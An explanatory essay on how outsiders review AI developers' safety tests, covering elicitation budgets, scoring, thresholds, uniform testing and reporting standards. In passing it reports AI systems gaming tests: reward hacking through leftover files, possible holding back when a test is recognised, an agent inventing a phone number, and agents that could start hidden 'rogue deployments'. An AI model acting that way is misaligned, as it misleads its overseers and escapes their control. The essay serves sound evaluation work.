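# Independent and adversarial review of AI safety tests

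## What a safety test claims, and what a review of it checks

A safety test of an AI model measures what the model can do, or tends to do, so that people can judge whether it is dangerous. Specialists usually call it an evaluation, or eval. Developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, test them for abilities such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. They use the results to decide whether a model is ready for release and what safeguards it needs. When a developer describes a model as safer than the last one, it means that the model scored better on tests somebody built, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains, so the claim is weak if the tests are weak.

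Developers design, run and report most AI safety tests themselves. In an independent review, outsiders check one of these tests and the conclusion the developer drew from it. The review is adversarial when the outsiders set out to find faults and have some way to press the developer about them.

A small group of outside testers, called evaluators, already does part of this work. METR, a nonprofit, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year, and in October 2026 the company began to give a METR team much the same access as its employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of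 partners but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September. Other testers write their own tests and run them on newly released models; Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* holds 78 such model reports.

In an embedded assessment, an evaluator's staff work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Before that, outside evaluators mostly queried a model through an external interface. They often saw only the final version shortly before release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes.

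Outside testing depends on the voluntary cooperation of the companies, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) points out. Critics have also faulted some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers the first year of the AI Security Institute, a British government testing body, judged the field too immature to certify any system as safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra wrote in September 2026 that there were still no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control.

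### One test from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could break into a small company's computer network without help from a skilled hacker. The parts of this example are standard in safety tests.

The developer begins with a path to harm in which a criminal with little training directs the model to attack a company and leaves it to work alone. To imitate this, engineers build 40 simulated networks. In each one, the model starts on an employee's laptop and has to reach a server and read a secret string from a file on it, a format known as capture the flag. Some of the networks will have faults. In perhaps four, the server never starts, so no model could succeed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats broken tasks like these as common enough to check for routinely. The choice of task can also be wrong, even when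 every server runs. No security staff watch these networks for intruders, and a model that is good at these puzzles may be poor at real attacks.

Biological tests have the same weakness. In the essay *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Batalis (2026) observes that spotting errors planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that a model can help a user rescue a failed experiment. The research group Epoch AI adds that current tests arguably miss the physical bottlenecks in making a weapon, though it is unsure how much weight to give that objection.

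A model only produces text, so to act on a network it needs a harness, which is software that passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and keeps track of earlier steps. On a long job, the record of those steps outgrows what the model can take in at once. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.5 model did better on simulated networks when the harness condensed older material. A cruder harness would cause some of the failures in the invented test, and those failures would be weak evidence about the model.

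The next part is elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and repeated attempts that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. The developer allows the model 10 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) for each network. When the AI Security Institute raised the budget on its own simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at 100 million. A score at the lower budget is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, and readers who treat it as the maximum will underestimate the danger.

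A program then scores the attempts by checking whether the model submitted the right string, and counts six successes out of 40. Someone who reads the transcripts, the full record of what the model wrote and did, might find that in two of those six the model found the string in a leftover setup file and never reached the server. This is reward hacking, and it can change a result a great deal. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from shortcuts, the estimate dropped to about six hours.

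The developer also needs a threshold, a level of ability that triggers an action such as stronger safeguards. Here it is eight successes out of 40, or 20 percent. If the developer picks that number after seeing the six successes, the comparison is meaningless, because the developer could have picked any number above six. The AI Security Institute therefore aims to define in advance which results would cross a threshold, and it drafts its methods, scoring rules and the general form of its headline claims before it receives the model.

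Because six is below the threshold of eight, the developer announces that the model cannot carry out a cyberattack without expert help, and releases it. The result does not justify this decision. Even with a success rate of 15 percent, a criminal can try many companies until an attack succeeds. At $200 an attempt, each successful break-in would cost about $1,300 on average.

Some of the faults lower the score and others raise it. A proportional gain of 59 percent from a larger budget would turn six successes into nine or ten, which is past the threshold. If the two successes that used shortcuts are removed first, the same gain gives only about six. By chance alone, six successes in 40 could come from a true success rate anywhere from roughly 6 to 30 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval), with the 20 percent threshold near the middle of that range. The model might also have recognised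 the test and held back. Someone who sees only "six out of 40, below threshold" cannot correct for any of this.

### Risk reports and safety cases

Developers seldom base a release decision on a single test result. They combine test results with other evidence in a risk report, a written argument about how much danger their models pose. The section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, makes eight numbered claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. This claim is supported by four further claims, about experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training these particular models received, and the results of alignment tests. The report then lists limitations, including the possibility that the models have stronger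 hidden abilities than Anthropic believes.

A safety case has a similar structure but a narrower purpose. It argues that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. For the invented model, the main claim might be that its release will not give unskilled criminals a practical way into company networks. The supporting claims would be that the model lacks the ability, that its safeguards block most attempts, and that the developer would notice the rest. The result of six out of 40 supports only the claim about ability. If that claim fails, the argument depends entirely on the safeguards and monitoring, and the developer needs evidence that they are sufficient.

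### Testing the model again, or reviewing the test

An outsider who doubts the developer's conclusion can run a new test on the model or examine the developer's existing test and reasoning. Only the second is review, but published accounts of "third-party testing" often don't distinguish between them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts outside assessments by function into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In confirmation, an evaluator examines how the developer did its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. One way to do this is replication, which here means running the 40 networks again with the same prompts and scoring. Replication would probably expose the dead servers, but it would also repeat a budget that was too small. In a methodology review, the evaluator reads the test's design and asks whether networks without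 defenders measure the danger at all. The Forum acknowledges that this cannot catch faults that appear only when the test runs. A holistic review covers the whole chain from evidence to decision. It is the most likely of the three to catch the leap from "six out of 40 at this budget" to "cannot carry out a cyberattack", but it depends on documents that describe how the developer meant things to work.

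In a robustness assessment, evaluators use their own methods. They might build different networks, or attack the model's safeguards as a criminal would. If they reach the same conclusion as the developer, confidence in it should rise. If they reach a different one, someone still has to find out which test was at fault. Supplementation means providing expertise the developer lacks, for example by having a professional penetration tester help design the networks.

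Of these, only confirmation is review. Replication is a borderline case, since running a test again only gives a second number until someone works out why it differs from the first. Robustness work produces valuable new evidence but does not examine the developer's own reasoning. Supplementation is part of making the test, and an expert who helped design it is badly placed to review it later.

OpenAI similarly divides its outside work into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject experts, and by the same standard only the methodology reviews qualify. Firm promises of confirmation were rare as of late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's safety framework 25 percent for third-party replication, because the company committed to outside testing only where it judged this necessary, and to replication only as a possible part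 of a deeper check that its leadership could order.

### Three questions to put to a safety claim

A reviewer can start with three questions from *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025): what exactly is the claim, what did the developer test, and do the two match? The brief applies these questions to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65 percent of the time. It concludes that a high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The score gives weaker support to a claim about specialised science in general, because GPQA leaves out medicine and engineering and uses only multiple-choice questions. It gives little support to a claim about general graduate-level reasoning.

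The invented developer claims that its model cannot carry out a cyberattack without expert help. It tested whether the model, in one harness and with 10 million tokens, could retrieve a string from 40 undefended networks. The two do not match. To say where they part, Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity:

| Kind of validity | What a reviewer would ask about the break-in test |
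|---|---|
| Content | Do the 40 networks cover the main ways into a company, including tricking its staff? |
| Criterion | Do the scores agree with an established measure, such as how the model fares in exercises run by professionals? |
| Construct | Does finding the string reflect skill at intrusion, or luck with leftover files? |
| External | Would the result hold on a real network with people defending it? |
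| Consequential | What happens if customers and regulators read "below threshold" as "harmless"? |

Safety claims are in one respect harder to support than claims about ability. Solving a problem without cheating shows that a model can solve it, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers used a poor harness, stopped too early, or set a task with no solution. A developer whose safety argument rests on a low score therefore has to rule out the other explanations, and a reviewer should expect to see how it did so.

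### Uniform, open to inspection, open to challenge

Proposals to improve on the present system make three demands of safety tests.

One argument is that every developer should face the same tests, because otherwise each company can choose tests on which its model does well, and nobody can compare the results. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reported that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test items) since 2018, but only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. No mechanism required the major models to be tested on any of them.

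Tests should also be open to inspection, in enough detail for an outsider to see how the developer got from the tasks to the conclusion. Otherwise people have to take the results on trust. The same standard applies to evaluators. Kaiyom and colleagues complained that the British institute had published results for five models without naming them, and that other researchers could not corroborate what METR and Apollo Research had found in pre-release tests.

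The last demand is that outsiders should be able to challenge a test and its conclusion, and get an answer. Otherwise, a developer can leave a known error uncorrected. An outsider might read the transcripts of the break-in test, spot the two shortcuts and write to the developer, who still leaves "six out of 40" in the risk report. Outsiders also need a specific claim to challenge, and Cotra doubts that companies supply one, since they do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could verify or refute. Under Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), an evaluation would start with such claims. The developer would state what it believes about its model's safety, and the evaluator would try to verify or falsify it.

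## Applying the same tests to every developer

Two developers' scores are comparable only if their tests shared every condition that affects the score, or if readers know how much each difference changes it. Suppose a second developer runs the 40 simulated break-ins on its own model and reports 14 successes, where the first developer reported six. The second model may be more dangerous, or its developer may have allowed more attempts or a larger budget. Under the first developer's settings, it might also have scored six.

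### What has to stay the same

Even when developers A and B use identical tasks, seven conditions can differ between two honest reports.

| Condition | How the reports can differ |
|---|---|
| Model version | A tests the version it will release, and B tests an earlier one. |
| Safeguards | A leaves its filters on, so the model refuses some tasks. B turns them off to measure underlying ability. |
| Tools | A's harness condenses older material on long jobs, and B's does not. |
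| Attempts | A allows one attempt per task, and B allows ten. |
| Computing budget | A stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, and B stops at 50 million. |
| Scoring | A counts every correct string. B reads the transcripts and removes successes that came from shortcuts. |
| Threshold | A treats a score of 10 percent as dangerous, and B sets the line at 20 percent. |

A model's name does not always identify the version. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the later version was the first model to complete both of the institute's large simulated networks from start to finish. Safeguards also vary. OpenAI (2026) pointed out in August that some outside cyber tests deliberately lower them, so the results do not describe the product the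 public uses.

Two developers could test the same model and publish figures that differ by a factor of six because they gave it different computing budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of cyber task, in skilled human time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For one recent model, that length was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made the field's progress over the past year look faster, with a trend about 60 percent steeper.

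Thresholds are often too vague to compare. Developers' safety frameworks have tended to define them with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", so no score can clearly meet or miss them. Even a developer and its reviewer can read the same threshold differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

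Published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, differ in several of these ways at once. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks and dropped the tool. It averaged results over five trials for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and five for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks and averaged over four trials. A model that solved 80 percent of those 477 could score from about 76 to 81 percent on the full set, depending on how it did on the other 23. Some of these changes probably have innocent causes. If a technical fault spoils three of ten planned trials in the week before a launch, a company may report just five.

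### One attempt or ten

Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models that each solve any given task 20 percent of the time. A allows one attempt per task and reports 20 percent. B allows ten and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11, so B reports 89 percent. In general, a model with success rate p solves a task at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, a measure that researchers call pass@k. If both companies had set their danger threshold at 50 percent, A would report a result well below it and B a result far above it, though both reports would be accurate.

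If a developer says only that it ran "ten trials", readers can't tell which score it is reporting. The average over ten trials is still 20 percent, but the score falls below 1 percent if a task counts as solved only when more than half of the trials succeed.

The right choice depends on the danger. A criminal who can retry unnoticed until something works faces odds closer to B's figure, while one whose first failure raises the alarm faces A's.

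Readers cannot convert A's figure into B's either, because 20 percent may be an average over very different tasks. A model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 20 percent whether it gets one attempt or ten. 89 percent is an upper limit, which the model reaches only if every task has the same chance of success. Readers need results for each task to do the conversion properly.

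OpenAI suggests that evaluators also consider reporting the expected cost of each success. This helps, because the cost depends less on the number of attempts. If A and B both pay $100 per attempt, and B stops working on a task once its model has solved it, both spend $500 per success on average. (This again assumes the same 20 percent chance on every task.)

The calculation also assumes that the model starts fresh each time. McFadyen and colleagues instead let models submit up to 999 answers within one long run, and in half of the runs told them whether each answer was correct. Repeated submission raised scores on all five benchmarks in their main experiment, and the feedback helped most on two of them. A report should therefore state whether the model received feedback on its earlier answers, since someone attacking a real network often does.

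### Proposals for shared tests

Under the most ambitious proposal, independent organisations would run the tests whose results developers quote when they release a model. A developer would submit its model at least a week before launch. The testers would apply a standard method and commit in advance to publishing the results. They could add a second score that used the developer's own tools. Developers could also hand over their private tests for the testers to run on competitors' models while keeping the questions secret. In the meantime, developers would agree on shared methods for public benchmarks and sign a joint report covering their current and older models.

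The precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published standardised crash ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. At first they complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Euro NCAP has revised its tests many times since, and it labels ratings from different periods as not comparable.

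The analogy is weaker on incentives. A car buyer gains directly from a safer car, but a company that buys access to an AI model gains little from the model's inability to help criminals. Supporters of the proposal think developers would have a stronger incentive if governments and large firms refused to sign contracts for models that no third party had tested. The proposal would also let each developer choose which tests to run. A developer could leave out the ones on which its model looks dangerous, so the scheme would need a minimum list that applied to everyone. Testers would also have to confirm that the model they received was the one the company released, which is difficult.

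Government institutes have begun to agree on methods. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, completed its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends that evaluators always use the same criteria and graders to score every model's answers, but use identical prompts and settings only for some purposes. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should adapt the prompt to that model, because a prompt that works badly on it would understate its ability.

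Testers who keep adjusting a prompt until the score rises may end up with one that suits only those questions. The network therefore tells evaluators to use separate tasks for each stage: two to five for exploring, roughly 70 to 80 percent for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the score they report. They should also record the exact model version, the company serving it, whether safeguards were on, and every setting they tried and discarded. The company matters because providers can serve the same model in materially different forms.

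This advice is hard to follow in tests of dangerous abilities, which often contain few tasks. With 40 simulated networks, an evaluator would have only 8 to 12 left for the final score. Two successes in ten tasks are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. But the network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks usually matters more.

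The guidance also leaves out most of the tests that bear on catastrophic risk. It covers automatically graded questions but excludes tests of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), safeguards, and what models tend to do when left to choose. It also doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so it offers no help with thresholds. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will next work on other common problems, with particular attention to agents.

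OpenAI's May 2026 playbook, which is mainly about agents, matches the set-up of a test to the claim the evaluator wants to support. To compare systems, evaluators should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance. To find out the most a system can do, they should use the strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably build. To test safeguards, they should imitate the strongest credible attacker within a stated budget. Every report should give the model, its reasoning setting, its tools and safeguards, the number of attempts, the cost, and the checks for cheating and broken tasks.

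OpenAI's example of a good comparison is METR's measurement of the length of tasks that models can complete. METR applies the same tasks, scoring and statistical method to each model, using a small set of reusable harnesses. When it expanded the task set and changed the underlying software, it announced the change and retested models.

The playbook mostly lists things to disclose. It sets no common budget, number of attempts or threshold, so two evaluators can both follow it and still produce scores that can't be compared, although readers would be able to see why. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents such disclosures as groundwork for standards that would allow comparison. OpenAI also offers its own open-source tool, Codex CLI, as a possible shared harness for coding tests. That harness may suit OpenAI's models best, so an evaluator who uses it should check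 the ranking with another harness.

Evaluators can compare models without forcing them all into one budget by recording how each model's score changes as the budget grows, then comparing models at every budget they have in common. McFadyen and colleagues did this for three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, using the same harness and prompts, on tests of programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* likewise reports results for seven models on the same two simulated networks at several budgets.

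Using the same token limit for every developer can also make all of their results misleading. AISI estimates that one of its simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If every developer had agreed to stop at 10 million, their reports would have matched, but all of them would have missed that models can complete the attack with more tokens.

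### The same questions for four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the closest thing so far to a uniform review of several developers. It grew out of a plan in METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) to assess each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026. It asked what these agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether such attempts could succeed despite the companies' safeguards. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), all four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used the models themselves. METR measured the agents' abilities with six benchmarks, four of them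 its own, and eight open-ended tasks that ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

METR concluded that agents at AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

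The questions, the period and the access to top internal models were the same for all four companies, but the evidence about safeguards differed. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. METR did nothing equivalent at the other three companies, so it had to rely more heavily on what they told it about their own monitoring.

The record of past misbehaviour was uneven too. METR collected incidents from developers' public reports, private disclosures by the companies, and cheating in its own tests. A company that searched hard for incidents and reported them freely would contribute more than one that did neither. Ranking the four companies by their number of incidents would therefore be a mistake, and METR's main conclusions concern the industry as a whole.

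METR ran a second round of assessments between August and October 2026. It now proposes investigating the same three things at any developer: its internal incidents and whether training may be hiding worse ones, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. METR has also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, which narrows the gap in the first report. However, METR's October assessment of AI-driven research covered only Anthropic.

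### Fixed tests and open-ended tests

Models outgrow uniform tests. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks so that results stay comparable over time. AISI reported that even with this limit, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the set's longest tasks, which would take a person 12 hours. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate how long a task the models could manage, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The set can still show that these models are better than their predecessors, but not by how much.

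El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, say that benchmarks used to stay useful for years but now last only months. They recommend starting with tasks so hard that the best models solve at most 10 percent of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

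A common test can also lead every developer to miss the same dangers. Developers' safety frameworks concentrate on known dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and most contain almost no commitment to look for unknown ones. If each company designs its own tests, one may find a danger that the others missed, which won't happen if they all run only the same list.

The other concern is that developers can prepare for the tests. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a developer can optimise for any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark, even without training on the test itself.

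These objections are strongest against a test that nobody is allowed to change. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, wanted standards for testing general-purpose AI but warned that rigid ones could do harm, and proposed a permanent European body to keep them up to date. The EU's AI Act leaves room for this because it requires developers of the most powerful general models to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" without defining what those are.

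Cotra eventually wants uniform standards across the industry, including internationally, but thinks the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for anyone to write them yet. For now, she would have outside investigators form hypotheses and look for evidence in many creative ways. Her argument is persuasive for testing whether a model might turn against its developer, but less so for a simulated break-in, where a program can check whether the model reached the server.

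The sensible response is to combine a common core of fixed tests with open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues describe an open-ended test in which testers give an agent one long, realistic task, let people help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and then closely study the record of what the agent did. In their trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable intervention by a person. The testers learned from the record that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review process, which a pass-or-fail score would not have revealed. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had approved it.

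Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests are poor at comparing models. With only one or two runs of each, luck can matter more than any difference between the agents, and the websites and services that an agent relies on change from month to month. The fixed core is therefore still necessary for comparison, which is partly why METR's report on the four companies used both kinds of test.

The core set of tests can change as long as the changes are visible. Evaluators can number each version, keep some tasks private, and run the old and new versions on a few of the same models so readers can see how the two sets of scores relate. When an open-ended test reveals a new danger, evaluators can add a repeatable version of that test to the next core set and run it on every developer's models. Until they do, the finding applies only to the model they tested.

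## Publishing enough for an outsider to check a test

To find the faults behind the result "six out of 40, below threshold", an outsider would need a report that includes ten items, each of which could expose a particular error.

| Item in the report | Error it could expose |
|---|---|
| The exact claim and its scope | The conclusion is wider than the test, as when 40 undefended networks become "cannot carry out a cyberattack". |
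| The tasks, or a sample of them | The tasks have little to do with the danger, or are too easy or too hard to show a difference. |
| Model version and safeguards | The developer tested an earlier model, or filters blocked answers that an attacker could still obtain. |
| Elicitation | A small budget or a crude harness held the score down. |
| Number of tasks and runs | The test was too small to support the claim. |
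| Scoring rules | The grader counted shortcuts as successes or rejected correct answers. |
| Uncertainty | Chance alone could explain the gap between the score and the threshold. |
| Transcripts | Servers never started, or the model refused, cheated or recognised the test. |
| Failed and dropped runs | The developer kept the runs that suited it. |
| What the developer withheld, and why | The claim depends on evidence that no outsider has seen. |

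Most of these items appear in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and includes a sample answer for each of its 28 criteria. One sample shows a test question with the pathogen and laboratory steps blacked out, so that readers can still see how much detail the question requires, and adds that its difficulty is typical of the test. In another, the developer states in advance that a score below 60 percent, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. When an AI model grades the test answers, the report should state whether anyone compared its grades with human experts' grades, because automated graders can favour models from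 their own family.

STREAM does not call for transcripts or an account of dropped runs. Suppose the developer runs the break-in test five times and counts 5, 6, 8, 10 and 11 successes. The average is 8, which meets the danger threshold. If the developer blames a technical fault and drops the last two runs, the average falls to 6.3. A reader who knows two runs are missing can ask for their transcripts and check whether the fault was real.

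The format of a test can also change what it seems to show. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59 percent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that both models had reached the ceiling of the easier version.

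They also looked at Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared the model's biology and chemistry scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When they added human experts' scores, they found that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the others.

### No harmful outcome in 100 trials

Suppose a developer asks its model 100 times for help with a dangerous task, and the model never gives any. If the true rate of harmful answers is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 100 clean trials is (1 − p)^100. A model that helps with 1 percent of requests would therefore pass the test 37 percent of the time. The chance of passing falls to 5 percent when p is 2.95 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the clean result is therefore compatible with any true rate up to about 3 percent, or 300 harmful answers in 10,000 requests. A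 statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper limit at roughly 3/n after n trials with no events.

Ten clean trials would leave the limit at 26 percent, and 1,000 would lower it to 0.3 percent. In all three cases the developer could truthfully write "we observed no harmful outputs". If a report omits the number of trials, readers can't tell how weak the evidence is.

The number of independent trials may also be smaller than the number of prompts, because testers often write a few prompts and paraphrase them. If the 100 prompts are ten versions each of ten originals, and the model treats all versions of an original alike, the developer has run only ten independent trials and the limit is 26 percent again. If the correlation between versions is a weak 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. That leaves about 53 trials and a limit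 of roughly 5.5 percent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats this correction as a first approximation. Kaur counts 100 messages from an expert who adapts each one to the model's last answer as a single trial.

Even a fairly precise report can leave out a number that outsiders need. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. As Kaur points out, users receive individual responses, and nobody can calculate the rate of harmful responses from the published figures.

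A clean result is also weak evidence if the testers' methods would have failed on a dangerous model. Testers can check this by trying their methods on a model they know has the ability they are testing for, which Kaur calls a positive control. Suppose a campaign of attacks draws harmful output from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. If it instead succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models, a failure lowers the odds by only a third. Kaur finds that developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them.

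The 3 percent limit applies only to requests like those in the test, and an attacker may think of others. Testing for rare harms also requires an impractical number of trials. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 at the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean trials, but the largest of eight well-known test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Kaur doesn't dismiss such tests, since 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a rate of 1 percent. But for the rarest harms, developers should present other evidence and state that a clean test cannot establish safety.

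### How completely developers report their tests

Reed and colleagues measured how much of the information listed in STREAM appears in developers' reports. They scored each chemical and biological benchmark in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most benchmarks, two analysts independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three authors then settled the disagreements and sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

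Some of STREAM's criteria apply only to certain kinds of test, so the overall comparison used 23. At least one report partly met 16 of them, and at least one fully met eight. The reports did worse on individual tests. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. By the same measure, the highest score for any test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

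None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question, described elicitation in full, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic, for example, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether these tested simple recall or the ability to plan.

The sample was small. Reed and two colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so typical reporting was probably worse. On the other hand, the companies had not seen STREAM when they wrote these reports, and all three researchers had helped write STREAM. The researchers also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

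*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of AI tests in general, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring measure in these results, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to run the test again. The maximum length of the model's output was missing from 95.6 percent. For tests of agents, the plan and limits of the test were always missing. The median benchmark had 10.7 percent of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for.

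For the 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark where both the developer and a third party had reported results, third parties supplied an average of 16.6 percent of the basic settings and developers supplied none. The data collection may have missed some settings, since part of the data came from software that scraped leaderboards. The missing settings still matter, because in 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold.

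In a preliminary check of nine developer documents, from the GPT-4 report of 2023 to the Claude 4 report of 2025, Kaur found only one reported result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. When the American standards agency NIST sought comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in 2026, it wrote that consistent practices for transparent and reproducible tests were only beginning to emerge.

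### The case against publishing everything

A full account of a biological test could help an attacker. It might describe the steps from a model's answer to a working weapon, show which prompts and tools get the most out of the model, or draw attention to a model with weak safeguards. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep elicitation methods and private test sets secret, because both are expensive to develop and useful to competitors.

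Publishing a test can also spoil it, because later models may learn the answers in training if the questions appear online. A high score will then no longer show ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore suggests keeping questions or answers private. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST does this in a testing programme it launched in 2026, which initially covers models that handle images as well as text. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one sample question carries much less risk than publishing the whole test.

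These concerns apply mainly to the tasks, the transcripts and the details of elicitation, which developers could share with a smaller group. None of them justifies withholding the number of trials, the confidence interval or the number of dropped runs.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, an AI industry proposal, sorts information about biological tests into three tiers. The public would normally see the research question, the general method, a harmless sample task, the main findings and the limitations. Trusted researchers, government agencies and other developers would also see detailed methods and full descriptions of how an attack might unfold. Training data, private test sets and specific vulnerabilities would go only to those who need them to manage the risk. Developers could share a vulnerability more widely after fixing it or after a set period, such as 12 months.

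This scheme puts the details of elicitation in the middle tier. Many of the experts consulted wanted them published, but there was no consensus. The public would therefore get only general facts, such as the hours that testers spent, and would lack the information it most needs to judge a low score. The Forum's brief does say that some experts argued for more disclosure when developers claim that a model lacks an ability. It also allows a developer whose model crosses a danger threshold to publish little beyond the overall level of risk. If developers followed both ideas, they would publish far more detail about reassuring tests than about alarming ones.

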